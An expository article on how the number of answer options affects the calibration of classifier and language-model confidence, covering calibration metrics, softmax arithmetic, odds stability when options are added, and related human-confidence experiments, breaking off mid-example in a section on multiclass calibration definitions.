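# How the number of answer options affects the calibration of AI confidence

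## What calibration is, and where a model's confidence comes from

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster attaches to its answers and how often those answers turn out right. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, urged that every weather prediction carry a number beside it, as Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) recount in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of research on human judgement. By 1976 psychologists had tested people on many kinds of question and found most of them too sure of themselves, though weather forecasters did well. Today the forecaster is often a classifier, a program that sorts an input into one of a fixed set of classes, or a language model, which produces text one small piece at a time. Either can give an answer a probability that is too high or too low.

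The same question can take several forms. Lichtenstein and colleagues used absinthe as their example. A true/false version puts forward one claim, "Absinthe is a precious stone", and asks how likely it is to be true. A multiple-choice version lists a precious stone, a liqueur, a Caribbean island and some fourth possibility. An open version just asks what absinthe is. (It is a liqueur.)

If someone is well calibrated, the answers they give with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in the true/false, four-option and open versions alike. But reaching that accuracy takes more knowledge in some versions than in others. Blind guessing is right half the time on a true/false question, so 80% is 30 points better than a guess. With four options it is 55 points better, and on an open question a blind guess is almost never right. Someone who picks the option they think likeliest must also be at least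 50% confident on a true/false question and at least 25% confident with four options, while an open question has no minimum above zero. A list of options also includes the right answer, which an open question doesn't show.

The number of options, K, is how many mutually exclusive answers a task allows. K is 2 for the true/false question and 4 for the list. An open question has no fixed K and may have several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that as the number of right answers increased, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, rose while its confidence fell by most measures. A plausible reason is that the model's probability is split among the correct answers, so each looks doubtful by itself.

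### From raw scores to a confidence

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. For example, four options with logits 3, 1, 0 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The classifier picks the option with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.81, is its confidence.

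*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a share p of the answers given with that confidence is correct. For example, 80 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident. This definition covers only the model's confidence in the option it picked. Stronger definitions also require the probabilities of the other options to be calibrated.

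Over a whole test, overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. The models reported 88% confidence on average and got 79% of questions right, so they were overconfident by 9 points. They were overconfident on hard logic problems from a law-school admission test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions.

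### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram shows these errors at each level of confidence. The analyst groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated, below it if the model is overconfident, and above it if the model is underconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignores the sign, weights the gap by the bin's share of all answers, and adds up the results:

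ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Take ten answers, five of them with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Lower confidence | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. Average confidence over all ten answers is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.70, so overall overconfidence is only 0.05. The high-confidence answers were overconfident and the others underconfident, so the two errors nearly cancel in the average. ECE adds the sizes of both errors without showing their direction.

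The ECE also depends on the bins. If all ten answers go into a single bin, it drops to 0.05 as well. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) warn about this kind of cancellation inside fixed bins. They add that neural networks tend to produce very high confidences, so one or two bins usually account for most of the ECE. Their alternative, adaptive calibration error, sets the bin edges separately for each class so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. It then averages the gaps over all classes and bins, which includes the many probabilities that ordinary ECE ignores.

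With many classes, that breadth causes a problem because most of the probabilities are close to zero and can dominate the average. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a probability of 0.001 for something that happens 1% of the time, which is wrong by a factor of ten even though the gap is less than 0.01. Nixon and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

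ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable, partly because researchers combine these methods in different ways. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and count only the most likely option, while Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. Sample size also affects the comparison. Lane notes that measured ECE falls as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same.

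The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. The ten answers above score 0.265. A fuller version adds up the squared errors on all K options, and some authors then divide by K. Anyone comparing tasks with different numbers of options needs to check whether the scores were divided by K. Without the division, spreading probability evenly over the options scores 0.5 at K = 2 and 0.9 at K = 10. With it, the scores are 0.25 and 0.09, so guessing appears to get better as the number of options grows.

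### Calibrated but uninformative

Someone who flips a coin on every yes/no question and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Half the answers are right in the long run, so the ECE is zero. But every answer gets the same confidence, so the confidence can't be used to decide which answers to trust. The same is true of someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always reports 25%.

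In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that assigns a confidence of 0.5 to every answer. Its ECE was 0.00 and its Brier score was 0.25. Its AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

The Brier score measures more than ECE does because it combines three quantities. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, resolution is how far accuracy in the confidence groups departs from overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. For the ten answers that is 0.065 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.265, and for the coin-flipper it is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The coin-flipper's Brier score is also lower, and therefore better, because the more confident of the ten answers were less accurate.

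### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Unlike an image classifier, which has a fixed list of classes, a language model has a vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a logit for every token at each step. These logits don't directly give the probability that an answer is right, so researchers mostly estimate it in one of three ways: they read the probability of the token that names an option, ask the model to write down a probability, or sample many answers and count how often the model gives the same one.

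Option-token probability is the measure closest to a classifier's output. The prompt lists the options with letters, and the researcher reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model must have the options in front of it. Otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability even though they are the same answer. Letters also keep each option to a single token. For a free-text answer, a common substitute is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025). An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, the square root of 0.36. The averaging stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long, but the result is not the probability that the answer is right.

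Kadavath and colleagues also proposed a way to turn any open-ended question into one with two options. The model first produces an answer. A second prompt asks whether that answer is true or false, and the probability the model assigns to "true", which they write P(True), serves as the confidence. This method fits two categories, and later papers classify it differently. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, group it with methods that use logits, whereas *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups it with methods that ask the model about its own answer.

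Stated probability doesn't require access to the logits, so it works with models that companies offer only as a service. The prompt asks for a number, or for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. Stated probabilities can depend less on the answer than they appear to. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models answers to rate. On average, the models rated the correct answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs they gave both exactly the same number.

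Agreement, or self-consistency, is measured by asking the same question many times with some randomness in the output. If 40 of 50 samples give the same answer, the confidence is 0.8. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) objects that this does not estimate correctness, because a model that answers "3" to 1 + 1 in eight samples out of ten would also score 0.8. The objection is right in principle and also matters in practice. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 for each question. Most of the analysis concerns OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models from 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, the largest of these models reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

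K also affects how often answers agree by chance. With four options, random answers agree about a quarter of the time. They agree far less often on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers run from 0 to 999. GPT-4.1's average agreement was 0.89 on GPQA and 0.46 on AIME, but its majority answers were right only 48% and 17% of the time. The two sets of questions differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of K.

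These sources of confidence can give different values for the same answer, and so can a single source. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text in front of each answer when they measured its token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Compared with accuracy, the scores after the bare question were underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, while those after the original prompt were overconfident in all 20. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the text also reversed whether the token score or the stated probability had the lower ECE. When the models chose a letter from a list instead, the change of prompt affected this comparison much less for four of the five models.

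No source of confidence is clearly the best. Ding compared three sources on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1-mini and found an ECE of 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated probability and 0.39 for P(True). Fifty questions are too few to separate them. Any claim about how the number of options affects overconfidence therefore has to specify which source of confidence was used.

Even with the source fixed, changing the options can alter several things at once. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked language models the same short factual questions with no options and then with four, made up of the right answer and three distractors (plausible wrong options). The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 35% to 73%, and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. These changes are about the same size, 38 and 41 points, so the model's confidence may have barely fallen while its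 accuracy rose to match it. That experiment compares a list with no list. The more general question is how the gap between confidence and accuracy changes as K grows from two options to four, ten or thousands.

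## How adding options changes confidence and accuracy

A model's probabilities over K options must sum to 1, so the largest of them can't be below 1/K. The minimum confidence is therefore 50% on a true/false question, 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

This floor limits how wrong the confidence can be, and longer lists allow larger errors in both directions. If the model knows nothing, its answers are right 1/K of the time and its average confidence is between 1/K and 1. It therefore can't be underconfident, and it can be overconfident by at most 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two options, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. A model that is right every time can't be overconfident, and the floor limits its underconfidence to the same 1 − 1/K.

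The cap on overconfidence assumes that accuracy is at chance, but a model can do worse than chance on trick questions. A model that is certain and wrong on every yes/no question is overconfident by 1. The floor on confidence assumes that the probabilities sum to 1 over the list of options. A language model that answers "true" to a true/false question and then writes that it is 30% sure is below the 50% floor. This can happen because a single stated probability doesn't have to agree with the model's choice.

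### How far ahead the best option has to be

Between the floor and 1, confidence depends on how far the best option's logit is above the others. Suppose it leads each of the K − 1 rivals by m, and the rivals are all equal. The part of the logits that all the options share cancels out of the softmax, which leaves

confidence = e^m ÷ (e^m + K − 1)

| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
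| Lowest possible confidence | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Confidence with a lead of 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Lead needed for a confidence of 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.48 | 3.58 | 8.29 |

The same lead of 3 makes a model nearly certain on a yes/no question and leaves it at 2% among a thousand equal rivals. The formula becomes simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

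log-odds of confidence = m − ln(K − 1)

With two options, a confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the top option's logit must lead the other's by ln 4, or about 1.39. With K options, if the rivals have equal logits, the required lead grows by ln(K − 1), which adds about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of rivals.

If the added options are plausible, the best option is less likely to be right, and a calibrated model's confidence should fall, so a drop is not in itself an error. In practice, the competing options are also rarely equally plausible. If the top answer to a yes/no question leads by 3 logits, adding eight options whose logits are 10 below the top answer's leaves confidence at 0.95, because the eight together receive less than 0.04% of the probability.

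### What errors in the logits do

Overconfidence requires some error in the scores. In a simple case, all K options are equally likely to be right, but the model gives one of them a logit that is too high by 1. The model picks that option, and the formula with m = 1 gives its confidence.

| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of being right | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
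| Confidence | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Confidence minus true chance | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Confidence divided by true chance | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The difference between confidence and accuracy is much smaller at ten options than at two, but the ratio of confidence to accuracy is larger and keeps climbing towards e, about 2.7, as the number of options grows. ECE uses the difference, so a model with exactly this flaw would get a better ECE on the ten-option test. Someone who sets odds on the model's answers would care more about the ratio.

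Whether adding options widens or narrows the subtracted gap (confidence minus the true chance) depends on the size of the error. If the logit is too high by 3, the gap is 0.45 with two options, 0.62 with four and 0.59 with ten. In general, the gap peaks when the number of options, K, is close to 1 + e^(m/2), where m is now the error. The peak is between two and three options for an error of 1 and between five and six for an error of 3. Beyond the peak, each added option lowers confidence more than it lowers the true chance.

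So far the error has stayed the same size as options were added. In practice a model is likely to misjudge every option by some amount, and it picks the option with the highest score, which is often the one it overrates most. The more options there are, the larger that error tends to be. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of two averages 0.56, the largest of four 1.03, the largest of ten 1.54 and the largest of a thousand 3.24. This increase works against the dilution in the table. If the errors are so large that one option usually scores far above the rest by luck, confidence stays near 1 while the chance of being correct drops to 1/K, and overconfidence approaches its cap of 1 − 1/K.

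Adding options can also make a model underconfident. Suppose a model always ranks the right answer first, but gives every wrong option a logit only 5 below it. Its confidence is 0.99 with two options, 0.94 with ten and 0.13 with a thousand, although it is never wrong. Each wrong option gets a small probability, and with 999 wrong options these add up to most of the total.

Adding options can therefore increase overconfidence, reduce it or turn it into underconfidence. The effect can't be predicted from the arithmetic alone, because it depends on the errors a particular model makes, how plausible the new options are, and whether the old options keep their scores when new ones are added.

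### Whether the old options keep their odds

All of these examples rely on an assumption called independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding or removing an option leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two others unchanged. If A has a probability of 0.75 and B has 0.25, A is three times as likely as B. Adding an option C with a probability of 0.2 should reduce A to 0.6 and B to 0.2, which keeps the ratio at three to one.

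In a softmax, adding option C leaves the ratio of A's probability to B's unchanged as long as each logit depends only on the question and its own option. The ratio is e raised to the difference between A's and B's logits. Consistent beliefs ordinarily preserve the ratio too, because removing C amounts to learning that C is wrong, which rescales the probabilities of A and B by the same factor.

The assumption that adding an option leaves the ratios between the other options' probabilities unchanged fails when the list itself carries information. If an examiner offers four dates in the 1840s, for example, the candidate can infer the decade. The assumption also fails when two options mean the same thing, which transport economists call the red bus/blue bus problem. In their example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the company then adds a blue bus that differs only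 in colour. Constant ratios would give each of the three options a third, reducing the share of driving from a half to a third. A more sensible prediction leaves driving at a half and gives each bus a quarter.

A language model that has all the options in one prompt doesn't have to keep the ratios constant, because the text of C is part of the input from which it computes the scores of A and B. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured the size of this effect in Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. For every text, they asked Jev to choose between the right label and the strongest wrong one, then asked again with a third option added. Because Jev's answers vary slightly between calls, they ran each version repeatedly and subtracted that variation.

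Every kind of third option changed the odds between the right label and its rival. On two banking and general-assistant datasets, the typical shift in log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.52, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the log-odds by 0.20 or more. These figures come from texts on which Jev gave both the right label and the rival at least 5%, so they describe contested cases. Over all texts, one extra option barely changed Jev's accuracy or its ECE, so shifting odds don't necessarily mean worse calibration.

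When Rajput and colleagues added labels from unrelated subjects to the list, the typical shift grew from 0.26 at four options to 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. The unrelated labels lowered the odds of the right answer and reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%. Adding labels from the same subject reduced accuracy by only 1.5 points.

Results from two smaller models in the same study show how much the effect of adding an option depends on the scoring method. Kev-4B scores each option separately, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding an option changed its log-odds by 0.01 to 0.03, which is close to nothing. The study also tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open language model, by putting all the options into one prompt and reading off the probability of each option's name. With this method, adding an option changed the log-odds by about 1, which is a factor of 2.7 in the odds.

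Keeping the odds between options stable doesn't make Kev-4B's probabilities better. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, Kev-4B treated it much like a separate answer. The odds of the right answer against the two wrong versions together fell by a factor of about 1.75, close to the halving expected if the ratios between options had stayed constant. Jev's probability for the right answer fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas constant ratios would have cut it to about 0.49. On contested texts, when unrelated options were added to bring the total from two to 255, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 75% to 58% and Jev's from 73% to 63%. Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option also kept the ratios steady, but it picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than when it saw the whole list.

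*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) tested two versions of Laya, a small open model that does the same job as Jev, with 2 to 35 options. Each longer list contained all the options from the shorter lists for the same question. The log-odds of a right answer fell linearly, by between 0.68 and 0.88 for each unit increase in ln(K − 1), compared with exactly 1 in the formula for confidence with equal rivals.

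A model that is right 90% of the time with two options would be right 45% of the time with twelve if the slope were 1, and 60% of the time if it were 0.75. Khan and colleagues fitted the line to lists of up to six options, and it predicted accuracy at seven to twelve options to within 0.6 percentage points on average. Its predictions were off by 5 to 11 points on longer lists drawn from a mixture of five subjects. They tested one family of models on synthetic text that another model had written and labelled, so the slope probably shouldn't be assumed to hold for other systems.

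Laya also broke independence, but in a different direction from Jev when Jev's list was padded with unrelated options. Each doubling of the list raised the log-odds of the right answer against a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07, so extra options seem to have helped Laya tell those two apart. Khan and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the results for long lists from Laya's answers to two-option questions. The reconstructed accuracy was within 4.7 points of the actual accuracy, but the reconstructed probabilities were off by 9 to 23 points. Laya's two-option answers could therefore be used to estimate roughly how often it would be right on a longer list, but not how confident it would be.

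At twelve options, Laya's confidence was 95% and its accuracy was 74%. Much of this overconfidence came from a software setting rather than from the longer list itself. When there are more than ten options, Laya's software divides the logits by 0.5, which doubles the differences between them before the softmax.

General-purpose language models also violate independence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models against six axioms of rational choice and found that, as a group, they followed this one least well. Adding a third option that was plainly worse than the other two shifted the odds between those two. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar effect when an option is removed from a values survey. Asked how important family is, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". After the researchers removed "not at all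 important", which had received very little probability, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The odds between the two answers would then have fallen from 12 to 1 to 5 to 1. The top probability would also have fallen, which can't happen when an option is removed if the remaining options keep their scores.

### Separating the number of options from difficulty

Extra options usually make a question harder, and difficulty strongly affects overconfidence regardless of the number of options. Comparisons between tests often mix the effects of difficulty and option count. Khan and colleagues mention MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning whose makers increased the options from four to ten and also chose harder questions. Accuracy fell by 16% to 33%, but that drop doesn't show how much the six extra options contributed.

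People are most overconfident on hard questions, less so on easier ones, and often underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in a preregistered study that gave 11 language models the same questions. Four of their question sets have a fixed number of options, so we can use the averages over the 11 models to compare the effects of the number of options (K) and difficulty.

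| Question set | K | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 4 | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT reading questions | 4 | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| True/false trivia | 2 | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Law-school logic problems | 5 | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

The models were underconfident on the two sets they found easy and overconfident on the two they found harder. Confidence varied by about 10 points across the sets, while accuracy varied by 37. Overconfidence did not consistently rise or fall with the number of options, since neither the true/false questions, which had the fewest options, nor the logic problems, which had the most, had the lowest confidence relative to accuracy.

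The logic problems allow a cleaner comparison because every model answered the same questions, each with five options, and only the difficulty for the model differed. Overconfidence still varied widely. Four models got more than 95% right. Three of them were overconfident by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the fourth, OpenAI's o3, was underconfident by 15. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points.

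Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test in which they could vary the difficulty without changing anything else. It gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess their age at death. The model then states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and American life tables supply the real probability. Widening the margin alone changed the models from overconfident to underconfident. For the 1-year margin, their average confidence was 34.2%, which was 24.6 points above the real probability of 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, it was 80.5%, which was 11.5 points below the real probability of 92.0%.

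Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than others. Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence rose as the best achievable probability fell. A model whose confidence tracked difficulty perfectly would score 0, and one that always gave the same confidence would score about 1. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17, and the six chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, a small Anthropic model from 2024, scored 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with the margin.

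The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy estimate of the chance of being right. Noise makes confidence respond too little to changes in accuracy, so it stays too high when accuracy drops and too low when accuracy rises. This explanation doesn't assume that the forecaster is vain, and it applies to language models as easily as to people. It predicts that adding difficult distractors to a question will lower accuracy more than stated confidence, which increases overconfidence. Making the question harder without changing the number of options would have the same effect. Easy distractors that don't change accuracy should have little effect through this mechanism.

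### People's confidence at equal accuracy

Researchers can take difficulty out of the comparison by holding accuracy constant while K changes. Zheng, Haddara and Rahnev (2025), in *Confidence increases with number of alternatives in a digit categorization task*, did this with 200 people who looked at noisy pictures of handwritten digits. In one condition the digit was a 5 or a 6, in another any digit from 5 to 8, and in a third any digit from 1 to 8. During the task, the program adjusted the noise separately for each person and condition to keep accuracy roughly constant. After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

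| | 2 choices | 4 choices | 8 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 63% | 64% |
| Confidence (1 to 4) | 1.88 | 2.21 | 2.43 |
| Response time (seconds) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.03 |

People's confidence rose with the number of choices, but their accuracy didn't. They also took longer to answer, which usually goes with lower confidence.

The number of choices may not itself explain the higher confidence in the eight-choice condition. The same accuracy is harder to reach with more choices, so the pictures in that condition were presumably clearer, and participants may have felt surer because they could see the digit better. The confidence ratings also aren't probabilities, so a rating of 2.43 can't be compared with an accuracy of 64%. The study therefore can't establish whether anyone was overconfident, only that confidence changed while accuracy stayed the same.

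The softmax formula suggests how clearer pictures could have this effect. For a calibrated confidence of 64%, the top option's score must be about 0.6 higher than a single rival's, but about 2.5 higher than each of seven equal rivals'. Someone who judged confidence by the size of this lead, without allowing for the number of rivals, would feel more confident with eight options than with two at the same accuracy.

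Two studies suggest that people base their confidence on the difference in evidence between the best two options. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) had 60 people identify digits from eight choices and used a neural network to estimate the evidence that each picture offered for each digit. They compared seven rules for turning that evidence into confidence, and the raw difference between the best two options matched people's ratings better than the softmax or the calculated probability of being right. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2026), in *Probability versus Evidence*, reached the same conclusion in three experiments in which people said which of three to five colours had the most dots. When the display had more dots of every colour in the same proportions, accuracy stayed the same but confidence went up, which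 rules based on probabilities did not predict.

With two options, it is hard to tell whether people base their confidence on the probability of the best option or on the gap between the probabilities of the best two. Li and Ma (2020) point out in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* that these rules are equivalent in a two-option task, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. With three options, the rules differ. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leave no gap between the best two, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 leave a gap of 0.25, although the best option has a probability of 0.5 in both cases. In a three-option task, people's confidence followed the gap more closely than the probability of the best option.

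### Adding an option that nobody would choose

Researchers can also keep accuracy level by adding an obviously wrong option, without making the original evidence any clearer. In *The presence of irrelevant alternatives paradoxically increases confidence in perceptual decisions*, Comay, Della Bella and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two shapes was larger. Half the trials included a much smaller third shape, which participants chose on only 7 of 11,751 trials. Accuracy hardly changed, but 72 of the 99 people whose results they analysed were more confident when the third shape was there. The increase was greatest on the hardest comparisons and occurred on both right and wrong answers.

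In a softmax with fixed logits, adding a poor third option can't raise confidence in the best one. The new option takes a little probability from the best one, so confidence falls slightly or stays about level.

Comay and colleagues compared four possible rules for confidence. In the one that fitted best, confidence is the probability of the best option minus the average probability of the others. With two options at 0.6 and 0.4, confidence is 0.2. Adding a hopeless third option, with a probability of 0, lowers the average of the others to 0.2 and doubles confidence to 0.4, but the chance of being right is still 0.6. The rule predicts that a second hopeless option should raise confidence slightly more, but when the researchers tested 18 people with up to three hopeless options, they found no clear further rise. This is only weak evidence against the rule, because the sample was small and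 the predicted increase shrinks with each added option.

A different task produced no such effect. Participants saw two or three clouds of dots and decided which cloud a marked dot belonged to. Adding a distant third cloud did not change their confidence. Comay and colleagues suspected that viewing time explained the difference, because the shapes had disappeared after a second while the clouds had stayed on the screen. When they swapped the viewing times, the effect still appeared with shapes but not with clouds. Participants took longer to answer when there was a third cloud, so it may have added some uncertainty that cancelled the boost in confidence.

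Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, reviewed these and related experiments and concluded that the effect of the number of options may depend on the experimental design. Miyoshi and Sakamoto also found, in a study of dot displays, that adding an option people almost never chose raised their confidence. By contrast, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *A novel behavioral paradigm reveals the nature of confidence computation*, found that people were less accurate but more confident with three colours (for example, 100, 80 and 60 dots) than with five (100, 80, 30, 30 and 30). The extra options in the five-colour display were weaker, so both K and the strength of the competing options had changed.

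Random errors can also explain the results of an older experiment on human vision. Baldassi, Megna and Burr (2006), in *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors*, asked people whether a striped patch was tilted left or right, and showed it alone or among vertical patches. With more patches on the screen, people made more mistakes and were more confident in them. The model that explains this assumes that people slightly misperceive the tilt of every patch. Among many patches, one is likely to look strongly tilted by chance, and people are more confident when the tilt looks strong. The answer was always left or right, so K stayed the same, but there were more patches that could be mistaken for the signal. Similarly, a classifier with more options has more logits that can be too high.

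### Options the list leaves out

A forecaster may have more or fewer options in mind than the list contains. For example, someone asked whether a blurred digit is a 5 or a 6 may notice that it also looks like an 8. *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Kozyra, O’Neill and Fleming, 2026) calculates how this would affect confidence, using signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a comparison between noisy amounts of evidence. In the calculation, the observer must choose one of two answers but considers k possibilities, and confidence is the probability of the chosen answer among all k. If the possibilities have equal prior probabilities and the noise is normally distributed, confidence is a softmax of the evidence.

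Suppose the scores are 2 for a 5, 1 for a 6 and 0 for each of the other eight digits. If the observer considers only the two permitted answers, 5 and 6, confidence in the 5 is 0.73. If the observer considers all ten digits, confidence is 0.41, even though the choice and its accuracy are the same. An experimenter who thinks of the task as having two options would then see the observer as badly underconfident. This suggests another possible explanation for the digit experiment in which confidence rose with the number of choices. People know all ten digits in every condition, so with two choices they may have been giving some weight to digits that weren't on offer.

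Considering more possibilities also changes how strongly different evidence affects confidence. With two possibilities, a small increase in evidence for the chosen option has the same effect on confidence as an equal decrease in evidence for its rival. With k possibilities and equally weak rivals, confidence is k − 1 times as sensitive to evidence for the chosen option as to evidence for any single rival, or nine times when k = 10. Psychologists had found that people's confidence depends too much on evidence for their choice and too little on evidence against it, and had mostly treated this as a bias. According to Kozyra and colleagues, it can be the correct response for someone who is considering more possibilities than the experimenter listed.

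Kozyra and colleagues then trained convolutional networks, a type of image classifier, on sets of two to ten handwritten digits. Each network had one output that named the digit and another that estimated the probability that this answer was right, so the 1/K floor did not apply to its confidence. The test pictures were either bright with heavy noise or dim with light noise, and the researchers adjusted them until the networks got 55% of each kind right. The networks were more confident about the bright pictures, and this difference grew with the number of digits, as the theory predicts. Overall confidence fell as the number of digits rose.

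That fall is the opposite of what people did in the digit experiment at roughly equal accuracy. One difference is that for a network trained on only two digits, the listed options are the only possible answers, whereas the people had all ten digits in mind whichever list they were given.

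## What being calibrated means with more than two options

So far, a model has counted as calibrated if its confidence in the option it picks matches how often that option is right. But the model also gives a probability to every option it didn't pick, nine of them when there are ten options, and those probabilities can matter. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose classifier assigns 0.9 to "no creature" in the road. The car should perhaps behave differently depending on whether the other 0.1 goes to "person" or to "animal", but a test that uses only the top probability treats the two cases as the same.

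### Four definitions

The model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_K to the K options. It picks option c, and the right answer is Y. Each of these definitions must hold for every value of q that the model reports.

| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | P(Y = c, given confidence = q) = q |
| Top-label calibration | P(Y = k, given c = k and confidence = q) = q, for every option k |
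| Class-wise calibration | P(Y = k, given pₖ = q) = q, for every option k |
| Canonical calibration | P(Y = k, given the full list of probabilities q₁ to q_K) = qₖ, for every option k |

The definitions of calibration differ in which cases they group before counting how often an option was correct. Confidence calibration groups all answers with the same confidence, whichever option the model picked. Top-label calibration also separates those answers by the option picked. Class-wise calibration takes one option at a time and groups every case where the model gave that option the same probability, including cases where it picked something else. Canonical calibration groups only cases whose full lists of option probabilities are identical.

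Canonical calibration implies the other three, because if frequencies match the stated probabilities for every list, they still match when lists are pooled. For the same reason, top-label calibration implies confidence calibration, but confidence calibration doesn't imply top-label calibration. Top-label calibration doesn't imply class-wise calibration either, because it only covers the probability of the option the model chose.

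Class-wise calibration doesn't imply top-label or even confidence calibration either. It does guarantee both for confidences above 0.5, because an option with more than half the probability is always the one the model picks. Lower down, the same probability can belong to a first choice in one case and a second choice in another, and the errors can cancel. Suppose these four lists are equally common:

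| Model's probabilities | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) |
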